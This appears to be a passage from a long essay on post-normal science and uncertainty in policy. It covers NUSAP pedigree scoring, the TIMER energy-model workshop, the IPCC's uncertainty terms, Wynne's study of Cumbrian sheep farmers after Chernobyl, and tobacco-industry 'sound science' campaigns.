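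In a text from InSIS, an Oxford research institute, Ravetz acknowledges a related problem that a Leeds student pointed out to him. He had relied on an idealistic and rather isolated community of academics to maintain the quality of science, and it was unclear who would maintain it among people in open conflict. He asks how his movement will distinguish real science by good citizens from pseudo-science by "bad populists".

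Supporters of the extended peer community can answer that experts are open to capture too, as the low estimates of water flow at Yucca Mountain suggest. But an industry can pay people to attend every meeting, while residents have to fit meetings around their jobs. Funtowicz and Ravetz noted that some American procedures gave support to people who intervened in decisions, whereas other countries ignored or obstructed them. Funding poorer participants would help, but it would not enable anyone to judge which of two rival studies was sound.

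The scheme also lacks a method for ending disputes. When a reader of his guide said she had never seen the resolution of a policy issue about poverty or health inequality, Funtowicz replied that by "resolution" he meant a process, not a solution, and that some issues might not be soluble. Kovacic and Funtowicz warn against "premature consensus" and expect repeated compromises.

Keeping assumptions open to revision is honest, but it is hard to combine with urgent decisions, which are part of the definition of post-normal science. A town that needs a sea wall cannot revisit its assumptions indefinitely. Florida's disputed vote count ended because a court had the authority to stop it. Post-normal science provides no such authority, so a council or a minister still has to choose, much as in the modest version of the linear model.

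Funtowicz and Ravetz give lead in petrol as an example of a dispute that ended. They say people came to agree that the health hazard was unacceptable even though the evidence was not conclusive. Dialogue may have contributed, but so did the fact that lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers were fitting to reduce other pollutants. This gave even people who doubted the harm to health a strong reason to favour unleaded petrol.

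### Who gets to call a problem post-normal?

Calling a problem post-normal shifts some authority from specialists to others, so people may use the label because they expect to gain from it. The idea is loose enough to allow this. *Where now for post-normal science* reports that some have treated it as a "cure-all" for a lack of democracy and others as the key to a sustainable future. Ravetz himself later wrote for climate sceptics. Kovacic and Biggeri acknowledge the risk of disingenuous use and insist that uncertainty about Covid-19 did not excuse sloppy science.

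Farrell defends post-normal science as a fundamentally empirical concept and rejects the charge that it contains an unexamined bias about how things ought to be. This defense works for the descriptive part of the concept, since we can investigate empirically whether the people in a dispute agree about facts and values. But the recommendation to extend the peer community needs separate support, from democratic principles or from evidence that it improves assessments.

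Calling a problem normal can be just as political as calling it post-normal. Officials in Flint treated water safety as a technical question their own tests had settled, which shielded them from residents' objections. Neither label should decide who is right. The residents had a better claim to be heard than someone who still cites the uncorrected satellite record, because they could identify the fault in the official assessment and bring water from their own taps as evidence.

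## NUSAP and the grading of uncertain numbers

Saltelli's questions about who wanted a model and who paid for it can't be reduced to a formula, but Funtowicz and Ravetz thought people could grade a number. Their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* sets out the NUSAP notation, named after its five entries.

- *Numeral*: the number itself.
- *Unit*: what the number measures, including any date or baseline.
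- *Spread*: how far the true value might be from the numeral because of ordinary error, such as ±10 per cent.
- *Assessment*: a judgement of how reliable the information is. It can be a statistical confidence level or a word such as "optimistic".
- *Pedigree*: a graded account of how people produced the number and how good its basis is.

Funtowicz and Ravetz matched the last three entries to the kinds of uncertainty in the three zones of their diagram. Spread expresses *inexactness*, assessment expresses *unreliability*, and pedigree expresses the *border with ignorance*, where modellers suspect that they have left out something that could spoil the whole calculation. The last match is rather loose, because a poor pedigree suggests that surprises are more likely, but a number with an excellent pedigree can still be wrong for a reason nobody has thought of.

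The IPCC's 2001 estimate of warming over the previous century would look like this in NUSAP form:

*0.6 : °C rise in global average surface temperature over 100 years : ±0.2 : 95 per cent confidence : 3, 4, 4, 3, 3*

The first four entries follow the IPCC's figures as Petersen gives them in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (2006). The five pedigree scores at the end are only illustrative.

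### Scoring a pedigree

Experts score a pedigree with a matrix that describes what each grade means. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002) used the version below, slightly reworded here, in *Uncertainty management in complex models*. "Proxy" refers to how closely what people measured corresponds to what they want to know.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Theoretical basis | Method | Validation |
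|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Many direct measurements | Well established | Best available | Compared with independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | Good fit | A few direct measurements | Accepted but partial | Reliable and widely accepted | Compared with independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Partial, with limited agreement | Acceptable, with limited agreement | Compared with measurements that are not independent |
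| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses | Preliminary | Preliminary, reliability unknown | Weak or indirect |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

The estimate of warming might get a 3 for proxy because ships and buoys mostly measure water temperature, not air temperature. It might get a 3 for method because researchers have to correct for the growth of cities and for changes in how ships took readings.

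Validation is harder to score. Satellites and balloons measure the temperature of the air above the surface, which is closely related to surface temperature, so the matrix suggests a 3. But in 2001 those records showed less warming than surface thermometers did. The score depends on what people compared the number with, regardless of whether the two agreed.

Suppose a council wants to know how much nitrogen from farms enters a bay each year. Its consultants estimate how much the rivers carry, which is a good fit for what reaches the bay (3). They derive their data from fertiliser sales (2) and rely on a partial theory of how soil holds nitrogen (2). The method is new (1), and nobody has checked the result (0). The scores total 8 out of 20, or 0.4.

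The single figure is convenient but open to objection, because the scores are *ordinal*. They rank the grades but don't measure the distance between them, so a step from 0 to 1 need not be worth as much as a step from 3 to 4. Suppose one estimate scores 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and another scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 1. The second has the higher total, 9 to 8. But nothing in the matrix favours numbering the top grade 4 rather than 6, which would leave the order of the grades unchanged. The first estimate would then have the higher total, 12 to 9.

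Averaging also assumes that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. An estimate with scores of 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 also gets 0.4, even though the 0 would mean that the consultants had measured something with no clear relation to nitrogen in the bay. Averaging across experts can produce a score that none of them believes, such as a 2 when three give a 0 and three give a 4.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues acknowledged some of these problems. They weighted all five criteria equally but said that which criteria matter most may depend on the number. They also charted the lowest and highest scores on each criterion, which shows disagreement without averaging it. The average seems acceptable for deciding which numbers to look at first, as long as the separate scores stay available.

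### The diagnostic diagram

A poorly supported number may not matter if the result barely depends on it. A pedigree of 0.4 for the nitrogen estimate is acceptable if the council's model of the bay predicts almost the same amount of algae when the estimate is halved or doubled, but it is a serious problem if the prediction changes a lot.

The *diagnostic diagram* plots each input to a model as a point. The point's height shows how much the input influences the model's result, and its horizontal position shows the strength of the input's pedigree, from strong on the left to weak on the right. Inputs near the top right are influential but weakly founded, and van der Sluijs and colleagues call that region the "danger zone". Inputs near the top left are influential and well founded, so the uncertainty they cause probably reflects real variation in the world rather than poor knowledge of it.

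### The TIMER study

Van der Sluijs and colleagues tried the method on TIMER, a model of the world's energy system. It was part of a larger model at the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), which had used it to produce one of the IPCC's emission scenarios.

TIMER had 300 inputs. The researchers varied each from half to one and a half times its normal value, using a method that also detects interactions between inputs. About a third of the inputs noticeably affected the projected carbon dioxide emissions. They then chose 39 inputs for closer study, including some that one of TIMER's modellers had named as uncertain.

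Nineteen experts met for two days in June 2001 in the Dutch town of Loosdrecht. They divided into three groups and worked through 18 cards, each covering one input or several similar ones. After discussing a card, the experts scored it individually. They also rated how *value-laden* each input was, meaning how far the estimate depended on someone's preferences, optimism or political strategy.

Three inputs came out close to the danger zone:

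- *structural change*, the shift of an economy between activities that need different amounts of energy;
- the population scenario;
- *autonomous energy efficiency improvement*, the rate at which people would use energy more efficiently even if prices stayed the same.

A purely statistical analysis would have shown that structural change had a large effect on emissions, but not that the model represented that change in a highly idealised way, with little theory, data or validation behind it.

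It might also have missed the nuclear depletion multiplier, which represents how nuclear fuel becomes more expensive as people use it up. This input had only a moderate influence on the result, but its pedigree was between weak and almost non-existent. Van der Sluijs and colleagues pointed out that if the model represents a process badly, the process's apparent influence may be wrong too. A better model of nuclear fuel might show that the multiplier matters more.

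The results were less precise than the diagram suggests. Most of the average scores fell between 0.3 and 0.6, so they did not separate the inputs well. Experts tended to agree more with their own group than with the other two groups, which suggests that the discussions influenced the scores. Experts also disagreed over how value-laden the estimate of the world's original gas resources was, even among those who rated themselves competent on the subject. This disagreement makes claim 1 (that scientists can establish facts apart from values) harder to defend.

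The vertical axis is also flawed, because varying every input by the same 50 per cent treats them all as equally uncertain. Few demographers would have considered half the projected population a serious possibility, whereas some of the other inputs could easily have been wrong by that much. The population scenario may therefore be high on the axis partly because the test was unrealistic.

Scoring the inputs also does not establish whether the model connects them properly. PBL's *Uncertainty assessment of the IMAGE/TIMER B1 CO2 emissions scenario* reports that the full project addressed this separately by comparing results from six energy models, which gave some idea of how much the results depended on a model's structure.

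The experts scored theory slightly higher than data, and validation consistently low. Van der Sluijs and colleagues concluded that energy modelling was a young field in which more research might at first increase uncertainty, and they expected emission projections to keep changing for the next ten years. Their view contradicts claim 2 (that more research reduces uncertainty), at least in the short run, and they sensibly concluded that the amount of uncertainty is a poor measure of a field's progress. The estimates of water flow at Yucca Mountain support the same conclusion.

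### The De Kwaadsteniet affair

RIVM had a strong reason to take an interest in uncertainty. On 20 January 1999 one of its senior statisticians, Hans de Kwaadsteniet, published an article in the newspaper *Trouw* accusing the institute of overstating the accuracy of its yearly environmental figures. He said it relied on too many model results that nobody had rigorously compared with measurements. *Trouw* put an interview with him on its front page under the headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives".

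RIVM suspended him at once. According to Petersen, Klaas van Egmond, who was RIVM's director for the environment, answered that models were "condensed knowledge" and that nobody could connect pollution with its sources without them. Van Egmond also said that politicians had to decide whether to act on the climate long before researchers reached the final truth.

The affair reached parliament within days. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, defended the institute's integrity and gave it more money for measurements. In return, the institute agreed to more regular outside reviews and clearer reporting of uncertainty. In March, records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, show that members of six parties proposed a yearly check on the figures. Each annual report would include either an independent auditor's statement, as a company's accounts do, or an open letter from RIVM's supervisory committee.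 One member said that a court had ordered RIVM to take De Kwaadsteniet back, and that his new contract would have required him to keep silent.

In the same debate, two members had a small argument about claim 2. A Labour member hoped the supervisory committee's recommendations would help reduce uncertainty. A Green member expected second opinions to bring more uncertainty into politics, and said politicians would have to decide anyway.

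RIVM then worked with Utrecht University and outside specialists on a guide to uncertainty for its environmental staff, which it released in December 2002. Funtowicz and Ravetz helped write the detailed version, *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003). Staff begin with a short checklist that covers the whole assessment, from how analysts frame the problem and which stakeholders they involve to how they report what they don't know. If an answer points to a problem, the guide refers staff to more detailed advice and a catalogue of methods, including NUSAP.

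This was a reasonable response, but De Kwaadsteniet had wanted the institute to make more measurements and test its models against them. A validation score of 0 would have drawn attention to the same fault without correcting it, so Pronk's extra money for measurements was arguably the more direct answer.

### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

The IPCC grades its statements with fixed terms, which it calls *calibrated language*. Its guidance to authors, revised in 2010, has two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Authors use *likelihood* when they can attach a probability to a finding.

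| Term | Probability (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100 |
| Very likely | 90–100 |
| Likely | 66–100 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66 |
| Unlikely | 0–33 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1 |

The IPCC's confidence scale serves roughly the same purpose as NUSAP's pedigree. But a pedigree has separate scores, so a reader can see, for example, that a number has good theory behind it but no validation. A reader who sees "medium confidence" has to go to the underlying chapter to find the weakness. The IPCC can apply its terms to any statement, though, while NUSAP is designed for numbers.

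Petersen shows why it helps to keep the two kinds of judgement separate. In 2001 the IPCC said that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases, which then meant a probability of 66 to 90 per cent. The IPCC had combined statistical results with its authors' opinion of how good the climate models were. It had no agreed terms for distinguishing the two, so outsiders could hardly see how much the opinion had affected the conclusion.

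Grading also allows experts to publish a number they don't trust very much. In 2007 the IPCC left rapid changes in the ice sheets out of its headline range for sea-level rise. In 2021 it gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 if emissions were very high, and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. A city planner can use that second figure. Van der Sluijs and colleagues had complained in 2010 that the IPCC's search for consensus gave too little prominence to such possibilities. They also warned that constant attention to uncertainty can make people forget what scientists agree on.

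Readers often misunderstand the likelihood terms. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50 per cent. They took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10. Letting them consult the IPCC's table did not solve the problem, but putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence helped. Budescu and others found much the same in a 2014 study covering 24 countries.

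Such mistakes could affect a decision. Party B in the invented example acts only if the probability of harm is above 0.6. If B reads "likely" as 0.55, it does nothing, although the IPCC meant at least 0.66.

These experiments suggest that the public would have trouble with NUSAP too. People who misread one familiar word may not do better with five entries, the last of which is a row of scores. The notation is better suited to analysts and reviewers, who can explain it to everyone else.

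### Uptake and results

NUSAP has had a modest number of applications. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) reported on four, which ranged from simple calculations to complex models. *An overview of recent papers in the field of Post Normal Science* lists another from 2009, on salmonella in pork production. But 31 years after the book, Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues (2021) were still proposing NUSAP and the diagnostic diagram as remedies for problems in energy modelling. Van der Sluijs and Saltelli were among the co-authors, so some of the method's advocates were the same as 20 years earlier.

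One likely reason is the work involved. Nineteen experts took two days to score 39 of the 300 inputs to a single model, and preparing the cards and analysing the results took more time. An agency also has little to gain from printing a score of "0.4" beside its main figure if its opponents will quote that score, particularly when rival agencies print none.

NUSAP also has no rule for making decisions. A 0.3 probability of harm can be compared with a threshold, but it isn't obvious what to do differently if the 0.3 has a pedigree of 0.4. The pedigree can still help in deciding whether to wait, because better research could change a weakly founded 0.3 a good deal, perhaps moving it past B's threshold of 0.6, but probably wouldn't change a well-founded 0.3 as much. NUSAP is therefore more useful for choosing research than for choosing policies, and van der Sluijs and colleagues used it to choose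 research in their work with TIMER.

The evidence that NUSAP works comes mostly from people who helped to develop it. Everyone who answered the survey after the TIMER workshop wanted more such workshops, which shows only that they found it worthwhile. In a later article, *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (2008), van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues said that the Dutch agency was not yet using the guidance fully in every project, but they thought that attitudes had changed and that its reports explained uncertainty better. If they are right, these are real gains, although clearer reports do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

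A stronger test would be to check whether inputs with poor pedigrees in old models turned out to be wrong more often than the others. Solar power is a suggestive case, because energy models of the TIMER period generally underestimated how cheap it would become. On the TIMER diagram, learning in solar and wind power, meaning how fast costs fall with experience, was in the next group of inputs after the three near the danger zone. It had a moderate influence in the model runs and a weak to moderate pedigree in the experts' scores, so researchers following the diagram would have examined structural change and population first.

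## The Cumbrian sheep farmers and the argument over lay expertise

In 1986 the British government told hill farmers how long radioactive caesium would stay in their sheep, based on research into a kind of soil that the hills did not have. This forecast would have scored badly on the proxy criterion of a NUSAP pedigree. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied what happened next in Cumbria, in north-west England, and scholars of science studies have argued for decades about what his study proves.

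### The ban

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Its cloud reached Britain on 2 May, and heavy rain that weekend washed caesium onto the uplands. On 6 May the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told MPs that none of the cloud's effects "presents a risk to health in the United Kingdom" (Hansard, 1986). On 21 May another minister called the levels of radioactivity "transient", though he expected small traces to last for many years (Hansard, 1986).

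By then the Ministry of Agriculture had already found high levels of caesium in young lambs. It did not act because those lambs would not reach the market until the autumn, but in June it found contaminated lambs that were about to go on sale, as Hansard records. On 20 June the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and north Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep for 21 days. According to Hansard, he assured MPs that the levels would fall before the lambs went to market.

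In July the government freed some of the Cumbrian farms but kept the ban on the rest with no end date. Scotland had imposed its own ban on 24 June, and Northern Ireland followed in 1987. The UK government later published these approximate figures:

| | Farms at the start | Sheep at the start | Farms under full restriction, end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1,670 | 867,000 | 8 |
| Wales | 5,100 | 2,000,000 | 299 |
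| Scotland | 2,900 | 1,358,000 | 0 |
| Northern Ireland | 122 | 53,000 | 0 |
| UK | 9,792 | 4,278,000 | 307 |

Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) gives a much lower figure of about 500 farms for Cumbria, the only English area under the ban, and reports that the number fell to 150 within three months. The two sources may have counted differently. According to Hansard, only 150 of the 280 Cumbrian holdings that ministers released on 24 July had sheep.

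Officials soon allowed farmers to move sheep that inspectors had tested. Sheep with less than 1,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram could go to slaughter. Inspectors marked the others with paint. Farmers could sell the marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter them for at least three months. The ban was originally for three weeks, but some restrictions lasted almost 26 years. According to the Food Standards Agency, the last farmers in England and Wales regained the right to move sheep without testing on 1 June 2012.

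### The wrong soil

Government scientists had based their forecast on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. They expected rain to carry the caesium into the ground, where it would stay, so that lambs would eat contaminated grass once and then recover. According to the UK government, a lamb on clean pasture loses half its caesium in about 10 to 12 days, so it would lose roughly three-quarters in three weeks.

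The Cumbrian hills, or fells, have acid, peaty soil in which caesium remains available to roots, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating the grass. Wynne says it took about two years for the mistake to become clear. Scientists had studied caesium in peat before, but mainly to see how deep it sank and how it eroded. Some ecologists later told his team that they had warned the government at the time and been ignored.

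A defender of the linear model can blame the science rather than the model. Betz's advice to hedge would have helped. Officials could have said that levels would fall within weeks if hill soils bound caesium as clay does, and somebody might then have asked whether they did. Instead, officials made an unconditional prediction, were wrong, and did not admit to a serious mistake.

### What the farmers knew

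Wynne bases his account on more than 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours, with farmers, their wives and representatives, ministry officials, scientists and others. His colleagues Peter and Jean Williams conducted most of them, and he joined them for about a dozen. The team also attended public meetings and markets.

The farmers complained mainly about advice that ignored how hill farming works. Ewes give birth in spring, and the farmers sell lambs in late summer and autumn, before the limited valley grass runs out. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on this grass, which was less contaminated, and doing so would have lowered the lambs' caesium levels. But one farmer said the grass would be "reduced to a desert in days", and another explained that selling 20 lambs leaves more grass to fatten the next 20, while keeping them all puts next year's lambs at risk as well.

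Farmers who took the advice and waited could lose their compensation, because they had not sold within the set period. Those who sold marked sheep got very low prices. Some lowland farmers bought these sheep, kept them until the caesium had gone, and sold them at a large profit.

Another official expected levels to drop once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw. A farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

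The best-known example is a field trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on fenced plots of fell and compared the sheep kept there with sheep on untreated land. According to Wynne, the farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition if fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later quietly dropped the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

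The evidence for this example is weaker than for the advice about grass. The scientists acknowledged in their paper, which Wynne cites in a note, that the sheep had lost weight, but suggested that the bentonite might be responsible. If the sheep on untreated land were also fenced in, their weight would help to decide between the explanations, but Wynne does not report it. He also cites no pre-trial record of the warning. The farmers' explanation is plausible, and the scientists should have considered it whether or not it was correct.

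The farmers also noticed that the measurements varied. One watched 13 or 14 sheep in a flock fail an inspector's test, but only three failed when the inspector tested them again. To get a reading he had to hold the counter against the animal's backside, and "sheep do jump about a bit". Officials eventually allowed for such errors. Field (2011), in *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas*, explains that they set the pass mark so that a sheep that passed had at most a 1 in 40 chance of being over the limit, which meant that most sheep that failed were probably under it.

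### Sellafield

The Cumbrian farms that stayed under restriction longest formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear site on the coast then still widely known as Windscale. In 1957 a reactor there had caught fire and scattered caesium and iodine over much the same hills. Farmers had to pour away milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much about the accident secret for decades. Many farmers suspected that the caesium on their farms had come from Sellafield and that Chernobyl was a convenient excuse.

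Scientists replied with a test that compares two forms of caesium. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and caesium-134 of about two, so old material contains very little caesium-134. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in a typical sample from Sellafield. Jopling told MPs in June that the ratio in the lambs matched Chernobyl and not "anything to do with Sellafield" (Hansard).

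Wynne says officials later admitted that only about half the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. If three units of Chernobyl caesium (two of caesium-137 and one of caesium-134) were mixed with three units old enough to be almost all caesium-137, the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 would be about five to one. That ratio would show that some of the caesium was old, but not whether it came from the tests or the fire.

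Jopling may therefore have been right about the lambs in June, when fresh fallout was on the grass. The farmer who said of the caesium "I still think it was here before" was partly right too. But the farmers who thought it had nearly all come from Sellafield were wrong, as far as anyone can tell. One of them pointed out that steam from the site's cooling towers drifted onto the fells just where the hot spots were. Wynne calls this "not unreasonable", since mist can deposit radioactive material. That is too generous, because cooling-tower steam is mostly evaporated cooling water. High ground near the coast also has heavy rain and peaty soil, which would explain the crescent without Sellafield.

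The farmers' most effective step was to ask the ministry how much caesium had been on the fells before Chernobyl, which a scientist would need to know to settle the matter. The ministry first sent a document with only post-Chernobyl figures, then some pre-Chernobyl figures for the coastal lowlands, but never any for the fell tops. The farmers concluded that the ministry was either hiding the data or had never collected any.

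### The deficit model

The *deficit model* is the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge. People who accept it respond to disagreement by explaining more. Wynne found this assumption in a 1985 report on the public understanding of science by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and wrote his paper against it.

When his team asked farmers why they did not believe the isotope test, many talked about the 1957 fire. The interviewers realised that this was an answer, though at first they had thought the farmers were changing the subject. The farmers could not check the test themselves, so they judged the people reporting it. Those people worked for institutions that had been secretive about the fire, and in the previous few months they had been wrong about whether the cloud would have any effect and how long the ban would last.

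Explaining isotopes again would not have dealt with that. The case therefore reveals a gap in claim 3, that disagreement narrows as uncertainty falls. Greater certainty among scientists narrows disagreement only if other people believe them, and people are less likely to believe an official after an earlier one was confidently wrong.

Wynne also argues that trust depends on people's social relationships and identities. He points out that farmers kept their suspicions of Sellafield out of media interviews, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. The farmers also accused scientists both of knowing all along that the caesium would last and of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance. Wynne thinks these contradictory accusations make sense as ways of defending a community whose skills officials had dismissed.

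Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* doubted that this talk of social identities adds much. Much of the farmers' distrust can be explained more simply, because people stop believing a source that keeps getting things wrong. Identity better explains why they kept quiet in public. It also explains their anger at being told how to farm by a government that knew nothing about farming.

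The deficit model is partly right. The farmer who blamed the cooling towers did lack knowledge, as did the official who recommended straw.

### Experts without certificates

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) agreed that the scientists should have listened to the farmers but thought others had drawn the wrong lesson from the case. Research in science studies had shown that people without scientific qualifications can contribute to technical decisions, but not how far their participation should extend. Collins and Evans called this the *Problem of Extension*, and they worried that their field was dissolving the boundary between experts and the public altogether.

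Harry Collins and Robert Evans regarded "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms, since a layperson is by definition not an expert. In their view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts who had learned from experience and had no formal qualifications. Such experts belong to small groups with a special skill, so the case doesn't support the idea that the public in general can judge science.

They also distinguished *contributory expertise*, which is enough to do the work of a field and add to it, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to discuss the work sensibly with those who do it, but not to do it. Collins, for example, spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, and learned to talk with them about their experiments but not to run one.

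On this account, the farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming and the scientists had it in radioactivity, but the scientists didn't have enough interactional expertise in farming to understand what the farmers were telling them. For the two groups to communicate, only one needs to learn the other's language, or a go-between can translate. Some scientists at a research station in south Cumbria came closer to this, since Wynne says farmers found them better listeners and more open about uncertainty than other government scientists.

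Wynne's wording gives Collins and Evans some support. He repeatedly calls the farmers' knowledge "specialist", but his conclusions are about what "laypeople" can do. Laypeople in the same valley who had never kept sheep would have known no more than the ministry about how fencing affects fell sheep.

The distinction also sorts the farmers' claims fairly well. They had contributory expertise about grass, straw, fences and selling, and on these they were mostly right. They had none about isotopes, and they raised good questions about Sellafield but also made mistakes. An extended peer community would let them judge both kinds of claim, while Collins and Evans would give their views special weight only on farming.

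The need for a limit is clearer when the outsiders are more powerful. In *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, Demeritt (2006) considers Collins and Evans's theory and two others as responses to the fight over climate change, in which industry-funded think-tanks were bypassing scientific journals and taking their case directly to the public.

The theory's weak point is deciding who has expertise. Collins and Evans wanted analysts to identify the experts before a dispute is over, because politicians cannot wait for scientists to agree. But the scientists who ran the bentonite trial did not recognise the farmers as experts, and a sociologist who had never kept sheep might not have either. Long experience isn't enough to show expertise, since people can practise a useless remedy for decades. A better test would be to record the farmers' predictions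 about the fenced sheep before the trial and check them against the results.

### Who sets the question

In 2003 Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff both replied that Collins and Evans had overlooked how people decide what a dispute is about. Wynne argued that they treated a public issue as a set of factual questions already chosen, and asked only who was qualified to answer them. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, added that people become experts partly because institutions recognise them, and that citizens take part in technical decisions to hold experts to account as well as to contribute skills. Wynne (2008) complained that Collins and Evans and several other critics had misread his attack on the deficit model. He asked whether such disputes are about knowledge at all or about people's "concerns and meanings".

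The official limit of 1,000 becquerels shows why the choice of question matters. Ministers asked how soon the lambs would fall below it. The UK government later explained that the level was "deliberately conservative in order to reassure the public and protect UK trade", and that experts had recommended it before anyone knew exactly what had been released. Field calculated that someone who ate a lot of lamb, 20 kilograms a year, all of it exactly at the limit, would receive 0.26 millisieverts of radiation, compared with the usual reference level of 1 millisievert a year for such situations.

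A cautious limit may well have been wise, since losing its export market could have ruined the industry. But somebody had to decide how much reassurance was worth and who should pay for it. Hill farmers were entitled to a say in that because they bore much of the cost, not because they were skilled with sheep. Shoppers, exporters and anyone in Cumbria who wanted to know what Sellafield had left on the hills also had a claim to be heard.

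Collins and Evans can accept all this. They said they wanted to separate expertise from political rights, so they can leave the choice of limit to politics and apply their theory to the measurements. But the choice and the measurements were hard to separate in 1986. Jopling described the limit to MPs as an internationally recommended level, and nobody listening could have told that it was partly meant to reassure them. Someone has to find such choices before politicians can debate them, and people unhappy with the result are often the first to look for them.

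The replies therefore add to Collins and Evans's theory without refuting it. Even if everyone in Cumbria had helped to choose the question, farmers would still have known more than physicists about valley grass and less about isotopes.

### How much one case can carry

Later official documents confirm that caesium behaves differently in upland and lowland soils, that sheep lose it on clean pasture, and that the ban lasted far longer than ministers had said it would. But the evidence of what farmers said and believed comes almost entirely from one project, and from Wynne's reading of its interviews. He attributes views to "many" farmers without giving numbers, and does not say how many of the 50 or so interviews were with farmers.

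He goes beyond this evidence when he concludes that the farmers were more willing than the scientists to reflect on the limits of their own knowledge. He is comparing what farmers said in private with what scientists said in public, and he acknowledges that the scientists may have suppressed doubts. The farmers also kept their doubts about Sellafield private.

The farmers were also an unusual public, because they had a rare and relevant skill and lived beside a nuclear site with a history of secrecy. Neither may be true of people worried about a vaccine, for example.

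The end of the controls can be compared with the official response in 1986, though both concern the same accident. In 1986 officials gave advice about pasture without understanding how farmers used it. Before deciding whether to end the controls, the Food Standards Agency asked farmers how they fattened their animals. At least 67 per cent of those under restriction used improved pasture, which lowers the caesium before sale. The agency also had sheep tested in 2010 and 2011, and Field reports that only four of 78 farms had any sheep over the limit.

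Wearne (2012), in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, reports that some farmers, mostly in Wales, wanted the controls to stay. They accepted that the meat was safe but worried that shoppers would not understand this and that Welsh lamb would get a bad name. This was the deficit model applied to shoppers. The agency considered the objection, planned to give consumers more information, and ended the controls anyway. Knowing how to farm sheep is different from predicting how shoppers across Britain will react to the news, and the agency had received no complaints from consumers. Officials had become better at listening to farmers, but they still had to decide whether the farmers were right.

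The Flint case is harder for Collins and Evans to explain, because the residents who sampled their tap water had no special skill in water treatment, only access to the taps and a strong reason to check them. Collins and Evans could answer that the university laboratory supplied the expertise, but it depended on the residents for its samples.

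## "Sound science" campaigns and the case that doubt is manufactured

Cumbrian farmers doubted government scientists because those scientists had been wrong about their sheep. Companies whose products harm people have a different reason to encourage doubt, since regulation would cost them money. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that many disputes over health and the environment last so long because companies encourage doubt to avoid regulation. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later headed the American workplace safety agency, had made a similar case in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008).

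Sarewitz thinks such disputes last because every side can find good facts about nature to support its position. Oreskes, Conway and Michaels think they last because interested parties spend money to make settled questions look open. If they are right, scientists should defend their findings and journalists should find out who is paying the critics. Sarewitz would instead set the science aside and argue about values.

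### What the tobacco companies wrote down

American lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. In a 1969 memo, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The writer thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in people's minds, and admitted that the company had no evidence that cigarettes were good for anyone. But the company only needed the scientific argument to stay unresolved, because people could then keep smoking while legislators waited.

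In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a report that classed second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer and estimated that it killed about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. A Philip Morris executive soon wrote that the company's overriding objective was to discredit the report. Drawing on the company's papers, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz described in 2001 how its public relations firm, APCO, set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition in 1993 with Philip Morris's money. APCO had the coalition take up many subjects so that it would not look like a tobacco group, and planned to launch it away from the big cities to avoid cynical reporters.

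*Sound science* became a political slogan for demanding a high standard of proof before regulating. Philip Morris also promoted rules for "good epidemiology", under which regulators would have disregarded findings that an exposure less than doubled a risk. These rules would have excluded the EPA's estimate that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 19 per cent, however many people researchers studied. Someone who honestly wants better evidence should be able to say what would be enough.

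Michaels describes a subtler method, in which companies pay consultants to rearrange data until a harm is harder to see. In 2006 he and two colleagues wrote about an industry-commissioned study of workers at four chromium plants, two in the United States and two in Germany. The combined data showed extra lung cancer at moderate exposures. The researchers then published the American and German results separately, which Michaels argued hid the pattern. Splitting a study makes chance a more plausible explanation for the results in each half, even if no data are altered.

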